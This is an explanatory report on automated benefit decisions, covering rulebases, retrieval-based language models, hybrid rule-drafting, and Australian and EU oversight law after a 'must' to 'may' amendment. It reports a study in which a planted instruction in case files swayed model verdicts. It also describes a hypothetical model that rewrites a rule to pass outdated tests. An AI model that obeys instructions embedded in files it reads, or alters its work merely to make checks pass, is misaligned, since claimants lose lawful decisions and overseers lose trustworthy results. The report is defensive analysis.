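A rulebase accepts only the facts its designers planned for, in the form they chose, whereas a language model can read a claimant's letter as written. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for American mental health support organisations that combines the two methods. GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings from a person's background, and formulas written by people then assess eligibility for each benefit. A worker can check a short list of extracted facts more easily than a page of legal advice. If the model misreads an income, though, the formulas will use the wrong figure.

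Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested a similar division of labour on invented tax cases. According to figures reproduced by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, GPT-5 working alone got 76 per cent of the tax amounts right and 24 per cent wrong. When it only translated the cases for a program with correct rules, and the system withheld answers that failed a check, wrong answers fell to 2 per cent and right answers to 50 per cent. The remaining 48 per cent would have gone to a person. An agency with enough trained staff might welcome this arrangement, because it would know which cases needed their attention.

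Reading free text also creates a risk that a form with fixed fields largely avoids. Sadhu and colleagues hid a false "registry note" in the facts of human rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation. The five models found a violation in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. They would have done so in many cases without the note, which changed the verdict in 19 to 41 per cent of cases. A claimant or an adviser could put such an instruction in a letter, so an agency has to test whether its model follows instructions in a file or treats them only as evidence.

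Noticing what nobody planned for may be more valuable. MR-ABW drafted sanction letters without helping the officer weigh the claimant's circumstances. A language model that reads the file could point out that the claimant missed an interview because a child was in hospital, even if no analyst had written a rule about hospitals. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which models, even older ones, identified the relevant legal issue in invented scenarios and picked out the provisions that might apply. But real files are longer and messier, and suggesting questions to the Colorado adjudicators did not improve their work.

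An officer can also ask a language model to argue against its own conclusion, which partly answers Leith's objection to rulebases. Before refusing a claim, an officer could ask for the strongest case for the claimant and check whether the file supports it. Another study that Posner and Saran cite found that GPT-4o could predict the outcomes of court cases accurately when it had arguments for both sides. The officer still has to judge the arguments, because a model will write a fluent case for a hopeless claim if asked.

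Language models can also look for mistakes in rulebases. Han and colleagues used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to compare 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program. For 43 of them, the tool proved mathematically that the two versions always gave the same result. For each of the other seven, it found an example on which they differed. Six of the differences came from mistakes by Opus 5.5. The seventh came from a mistake in the reference program, which gave widowed taxpayers an allowance of $400,000 where the official instructions said $200,000.

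## Keeping advice lawful as the law changes: updating, responsibility and outside review

Advice that passes a test today can be wrong tomorrow if Parliament changes the law, even though the software is the same. The Australian amendment of April 2022 made only a small change, from "must" to "may" in the power to cancel an unemployed person's payment, but the agencies kept cancelling payments automatically for more than two years. The old wording can survive in different places depending on whether an agency applies the power with a rulebase, a language model with retrieval, or a hybrid in which a language model drafts the rules.

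### The amendment in a rulebase

To update a rulebase, somebody has to find every rule that relied on the old wording. The rule that cancels the payment obviously needs a new condition, that the decision-maker chooses to cancel. No other rule can supply that fact, so the program will now stop and ask an officer. Less obvious rules may need changing too. One might select a letter warning people that their next failure will end their payment. Another might count the four weeks without payment from the date of the failure, when the agency should now count from the officer's decision.

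Nobody can find these rules by reading through a large system. The Australian veterans' rulebase had more than 9,700 rules by 2007, according to *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan, 2007), a speech by the Commonwealth Ombudsman of the time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's current guide, *Automated Decision-making* (2025), recommends labelling each rule with the section of the Act it came from. An analyst can then list every rule labelled with section 42AF(2). The list will still miss any rule whose author cited the department's manual instead, and any letter template stored outside the rulebase.

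Sometimes the agency must also keep the old rule. Hogan-Doran, in *Computer says "no"*, quotes a judge, Melissa Perry, who says that systems must be kept up to date but still be able to apply the law "as it stands at previous points in time". If failures before 8 April 2022 stayed under the old wording, the rulebase would need both versions of the rule and a condition that selects between them by date.

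Two test cases would catch most of these faults. Both concern the same man, who has reached the third penalty and has no excuse. The expected result is "cancel" if he missed his appointment on 7 April and "refer to an officer" if he missed it on 8 April. Someone has to work out both results from the Act itself, because the department's description of the rule may be out of date.

The second case would also catch a more tempting mistake. Because officers' time is expensive, a designer might have the program make the choice itself, for example by cancelling unless the file records a vulnerability. The rule would look up to date because it included the new condition. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, which means applying a fixed test where the law requires someone to consider the individual case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*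 (2026), written for departments that want a bill drafted, warns that Senate committees look for this risk.

### The amendment in a document store

To update a language model with retrieval, someone replaces the old section of the Act in the document store with the new one, rather than rewriting a cancellation rule. This may take only a few minutes. But the old law can remain in another copy of the Act, in the department's guidance, in the model's standing instructions, or in what the model learned in training.

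If both versions of the section are in the store, similarity search is a poor way to choose between them. They differ by one word, so the lists of numbers that represent them will be almost identical. The software has to filter passages by date, so someone must record when each passage came into force and when it stopped applying.

Outdated guidance may be more dangerous than an outdated copy of the Act. An officer might type, "He missed his appointment and has no excuse, so what happens to his payment?" That wording is closer to a staff manual's than to a statute's, so the search may select the manual and leave out the amended section of the Act. If the manual still describes automatic cancellation, the model will summarise it accurately but give the officer the wrong rule.

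Experiments on general knowledge show that adding the current text is not enough if outdated text remains. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on retrieved material that included outdated facts. The outdated material made answers less accurate and sometimes misled the models even when the current information was also available. The remedy is to delete or label obsolete text.

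Training can interfere in the opposite way, by making a model resist a correct update. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models documents with altered answers. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was far from the truth. Newer models may behave differently, but this suggests that a model would more readily adopt a small rise in a benefit rate from a retrieved document than an amendment that reverses a long-standing rule.

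If the model answers that the man's payment "may be cancelled", an officer could take this to mean only that cancellation is possible, and not realise that the choice is theirs. A test that looks for the right word and the right citation would pass this answer, because it repeats the new wording. A better test is to ask the model what the officer must decide before the payment stops, and pass only answers that mention the option of not cancelling.

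The agency should put that question to the system in several wordings, run each one repeatedly, and save the retrieved passages with the answers. The passages will show whether the system is still using an old manual. The agency can then restore the old section in a test copy of the store. If the answers are the same with either version, something other than the Act is determining them, probably the guidance, the instructions or the training.

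While an update is under way, the agency needs a way to stop bad advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide suggests that agencies put an alert in the system as soon as policy changes, turn off the affected part and have trained officers decide those cases by hand. In a rulebase, the affected part is an identifiable set of rules, but a language model has no separate part for cancellations that an agency could turn off. The agency can add a filter that blocks questions about cancellations, but the filter has to catch even questions like "will he lose his money?" If it can't do so reliably, it is safest to switch off the assistant until the update is ready. The agency will then depend on officers who still know how to work without the assistant.

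### Language models that write the rules

The hybrid design uses a language model only when the law changes. The model reads the amended section and drafts new rules, which people check. A rulebase then applies the rules to individual cases without the language model, so two claimants with the same recorded facts get the same result, and the officer can still inspect the trace.

Researchers at Georgetown University tested the drafting step on food stamp and Medicaid policies from seven states, according to the Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o about eligibility without giving them the policy documents, then asked GPT-4o with the documents. They also had models fill in a template for eligibility rules and write software code. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary of the research, also titled *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the work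 ran from June 2024 to February 2025 and began alongside a public challenge with twelve American and Canadian teams.

The models could extract usable rules when they had the policy documents and a well-designed template, and they did better when the prompts were detailed and the logic was simple. Ordinary web chatbots gave mixed results and often risked stating wrong information confidently. The researchers concluded that people must review what the models produce, and that states could help by publishing their policies in a form software can read.

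Models have improved greatly since then, as the 2026 experiment with American tax forms showed. But the logic of "may" is trivial, and the difficulty is in settling who has to make the choice. A model might add the condition "and cancellation is appropriate" and then write a definition of "appropriate" that a computer can apply. A reviewer could easily approve such a rule, because it contains the new condition and reads well.

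As a safeguard, a second person can write the rule from the Act without seeing the model's draft. Software can then search for a case where the two versions give different results. If one version refers the man to an officer and the other cancels his payment, the reviewers know what to look up. Using a second language model would be cheaper, but both models might make the same mistake, particularly if both learned the old rule in training.

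Debugging a program against known answers can also bring back an outdated rule. Suppose the agency updates the Act but not its test cases. The model drafts the new rule correctly, but the expected result for a man with no excuse is still "cancel". The program fails that test, so the model restores automatic cancellation, and every test then passes. The policy team therefore has to revise the expected results before the model starts work, and should investigate whenever a model changes a rule to satisfy an old test.

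The Georgetown experiments belong to a wider movement called Rules as Code, whose supporters want governments to produce official machine-readable versions of their laws. The Australasian Society for Computers and Law's *Submission* (2023) to the Robodebt royal commission recommends drafting the coded rules together with the legislation, so that officials can test a bill before Parliament votes on it. It also proposes a public digital version of social and tax policies that anyone could use to check an agency's results.

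This would have had a good chance of exposing the problem with "may". A programmer coding the amended section would have needed a source for the new condition and would have had to ask who was going to choose. That question would have come up before the bill passed, while the two agencies were emailing about it. The answer might still have been wrong, since the policy team believed the amendment changed nothing. Publishing the code offers a second chance to catch the problem, because a welfare lawyer could have compared the coded rule with the Act. However, the coded version must not replace the Act. If officials test their systems only against the published code, an error in it will spread to every system that uses it.

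### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Checking that software does what its designers specified now takes much less effort. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel. Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, including unusual combinations of facts that nobody thought to test.

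A benefits agency could use the same method on its rulebase, but it would first have to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the cancellation rule, two are plausible:

```
Specification written from the old practice
  For every case, the program cancels the payment
    if and only if P has persistently failed to meet requirements
    and P has no reasonable excuse

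Specification written from the amended Act
  For every case, if the program cancels the payment, then
    P has persistently failed to meet requirements
    and P has no reasonable excuse
    and an officer has recorded a decision to cancel
```

A program that cancels payments automatically satisfies the first specification and violates the second. The Australian employment department tested its software against business rules that nobody had changed in 2022, so it would probably have written the first specification. It would then have proved the software correct while the software went on cancelling payments unlawfully.

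The proof shows only that the code matches the specification. A person still has to compare the specification with the statute, but that is a smaller task than comparing thousands of lines of code with the statute. Even the second specification guarantees only that an officer recorded a decision, so an officer who clicks "cancel" in every case without reading the file would satisfy it.

### When the supplier replaces the model

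A rulebase stays the same until somebody edits it. With a rented language model, the supplier may replace the model even when the agency's instructions and documents and the law are unchanged. Suppliers often let customers keep using a particular version, but they eventually withdraw old ones. The tests by Simpson and colleagues and by Vals AI suggest that accuracy can rise or fall when the model is replaced.

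An average score can hide what has changed. Suppose an agency puts the same 1,000 questions to the old and new models:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new model raises accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent but gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right. If most of the 40 concern cancellations, an office that handles only cancellations will get worse advice, and its officers have learned to trust the system after months of good answers. The agency therefore needs to compare the results question by question. It should also run the old model twice, because some answers will differ between runs of the same model.

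The Commonwealth Ombudsman's advice to test a system after each modification does not, read literally, cover changes the supplier makes. For a language model, the agency should retest whenever the law, the documents, the instructions or the model changes. It can learn of a model change and compare the two versions only if the contract requires the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version available long enough.

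An agency can avoid forced replacement by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, as the researchers in Colorado did to protect claimants' records. The model then stays the same, but its knowledge from training gets older every year, so the agency depends more and more on current documents to correct it.

### Safeguards written for expert systems

Australia was early to write safeguards for automated decisions, though not all of its advice suits a language model. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the federal government on administrative law, published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. The Council had surveyed the expert systems that agencies were using or planning, for tasks as different as assessing ships' ballast water and deciding family payments. According to McMillan, the report's 27 principles rested on five values: lawfulness,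 fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. The Ombudsman's office and other agencies turned the principles into a practical guide in 2007, and the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department updated it in 2025.

**Discretion should stay with a person.** The council thought that systems which make decisions, rather than help an official make them, were generally suitable only for decisions that involve no discretion. This principle applies equally to language models. Because a model can read a whole file and write a sensible-looking assessment, agencies may be more tempted to let it choose than they were with a rulebase. But the power to choose belongs to whoever the statute names, and a better assessment does not in itself transfer that power.

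The guide recommends that a system require officers to record their reasoning on matters of judgement. This needs changing for language models. When officers had to write the reasons themselves, the text was some evidence that they had thought about the case, but a language model can write a persuasive paragraph about hardship and proportionality for an officer who has considered neither. Agencies could require officers to write a short note of their own view before the model's draft appears, and keep both texts so that a reviewer can see how often the officer's view differs from the draft.

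**Each system needs someone responsible for its rules.** The 2007 guide gives this job to a "policy owner", who must verify that the rules match the statute and remain accurate when legislation, policy, procedure or the courts' interpretation changes. This requirement works for language models as written, though the owner has more to look after: the documents, the standing instructions, the test questions and the choice of model. Different teams often control these. If the policy team updates the manual but a technical team holds the instructions, the model may receive the new law alongside sample answers based on the old law. The guide also states that an agency keeps its duties when it hires an outside supplier.

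**Each rule should follow the statute and cite its source.** This principle can't be applied to the language model itself, which has no separate rules to label, and the citations in its answers are a poor substitute. It is still useful for the document store, where each passage can carry its section number and dates, and for the rulebase in a hybrid system.

**Keeping earlier versions usable.** Agencies often have to decide a claim under the law from years earlier, so the guide advises them to keep old versions of their rules. This advice needs changing for language models, because their answers depend on more than the law. To reproduce advice from 2024, an agency would need that year's documents, instructions and model, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Even with all of them, a rerun could produce a different answer, so the agency should save the answer the officer saw. To decide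 an old claim now, it needs the old documents and a current model that it has tested on them.

The guide calls for an audit trail, generated from the rules, that records how the rules and facts led to the decision. The trail should be protected from alteration and clear enough to support a statement of reasons. A language model cannot meet this standard as written. The agency can log the officer's question, the retrieved passages, the instructions, the model version, the answer and any edits, but this log cannot identify the rule that determined the result.

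A hybrid system meets all six principles with fewer changes, because the rulebase still produces the trace. It is weaker on claims that depend on a letter or a medical report, because someone or something must first convert these into facts the rules can use.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 generally classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke those benefits. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The agency must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for such systems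 until 2 December 2027.

The Act has exceptions for some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment. A supplier could try to claim these exceptions for a program that summarises files, although a summary that omits an illness can affect the decision as much as a recommendation can. It is also unclear how many older systems the Act covers. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people but includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and an expert system arguably does both.

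These oversight duties would have helped in some of the cases that went wrong. Training on over-reliance, for example, might have helped the Dutch officers who sent sanction letters without weighing the claimant's circumstances. But the duties do little to guard against a missed amendment, because an officer with the authority to override a cancellation also has to know that the law now offers a choice. The Act requires a fresh assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. A supplier's new model could count as one, but an amendment to benefit law does not in itself modify the system.

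The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* gives a more practical account of oversight, in which the person deciding may need enough time, access to the source information, an understanding of the system, and both the authority and the practical ability to reject its output. An agency can check several of these directly, for instance by measuring how long officers spend on a case and how often they depart from the advice.

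### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions by federal agencies. The robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework in July 2023, and the government agreed in principle. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

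Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is unlikely to support it. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Attorney-General as saying the department was still consulting to make its own framework "appropriate, effective, and durable".

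For now, agencies rely on guidance and on whatever each statute provides. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments that a system needs an express provision in legislation to make a decision itself, and that they must consult the Attorney-General's Department before requesting one. The legislation should name a position, usually a minister or the head of the agency, whose holder is ultimately responsible. The program's decision then counts in law as that person's. This gives claimants and courts someone to hold responsible, but it does not ensure that the named person knows how the system works or hears about a change in the law.

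The same note counts recommendations and summaries as automated decision-making, but requires express authority only where the system makes the decision. A language model that drafts every refusal for an officer's signature could therefore operate without specific permission from Parliament. This is defensible if the officer really decides, so the practical checks that the New South Wales Ombudsman describes are important.

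The Human Technology Institute's *Use of ADM by Government* (2025), a response to the consultation, argues for rules that do not depend on the technology. Such rules work well for duties owed to the claimant, because an agency should have lawful authority and be able to give correct reasons whether it used a rulebase, a language model or a clerk. They work less well for technical duties. Publishing the coded rules would reveal a great deal about a rulebase, but for a language model the agency would have to publish its documents, instructions and test results instead.

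### Who checks from outside

An outside reader who starts from the Act is more likely to find a missed amendment than staff who share the policy team's beliefs about it. The royal commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australasian Society for Computers and Law adds that someone outside the department should watch appeals and complaints for patterns.

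People also need to be able to challenge individual decisions, but they often lack the information to do so. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) treats the ability to challenge a decision effectively as critical to fairness. A claimant who receives only the officer's letter cannot tell that a language model summarised the file, or that the model relied on last year's manual. Giving the claimant the model's advice and the passages it used would make both easier to discover. Better information alone may not get the claimant a remedy, however, as *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (Huggins, 2025) describes Australia's legal protections for people harmed by automated decisions as comparatively weak.

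Outsiders often do not know which systems exist. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the OAIC, the federal information regulator, reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17 per cent) disclosed that they did so, though some of the others may not have used that authority.

From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the kinds of personal information those decisions use. This will help outsiders find the systems. To check a system after the law changes, they would also need to know which sections of which Acts it applies, but the amendments do not require agencies to publish that.
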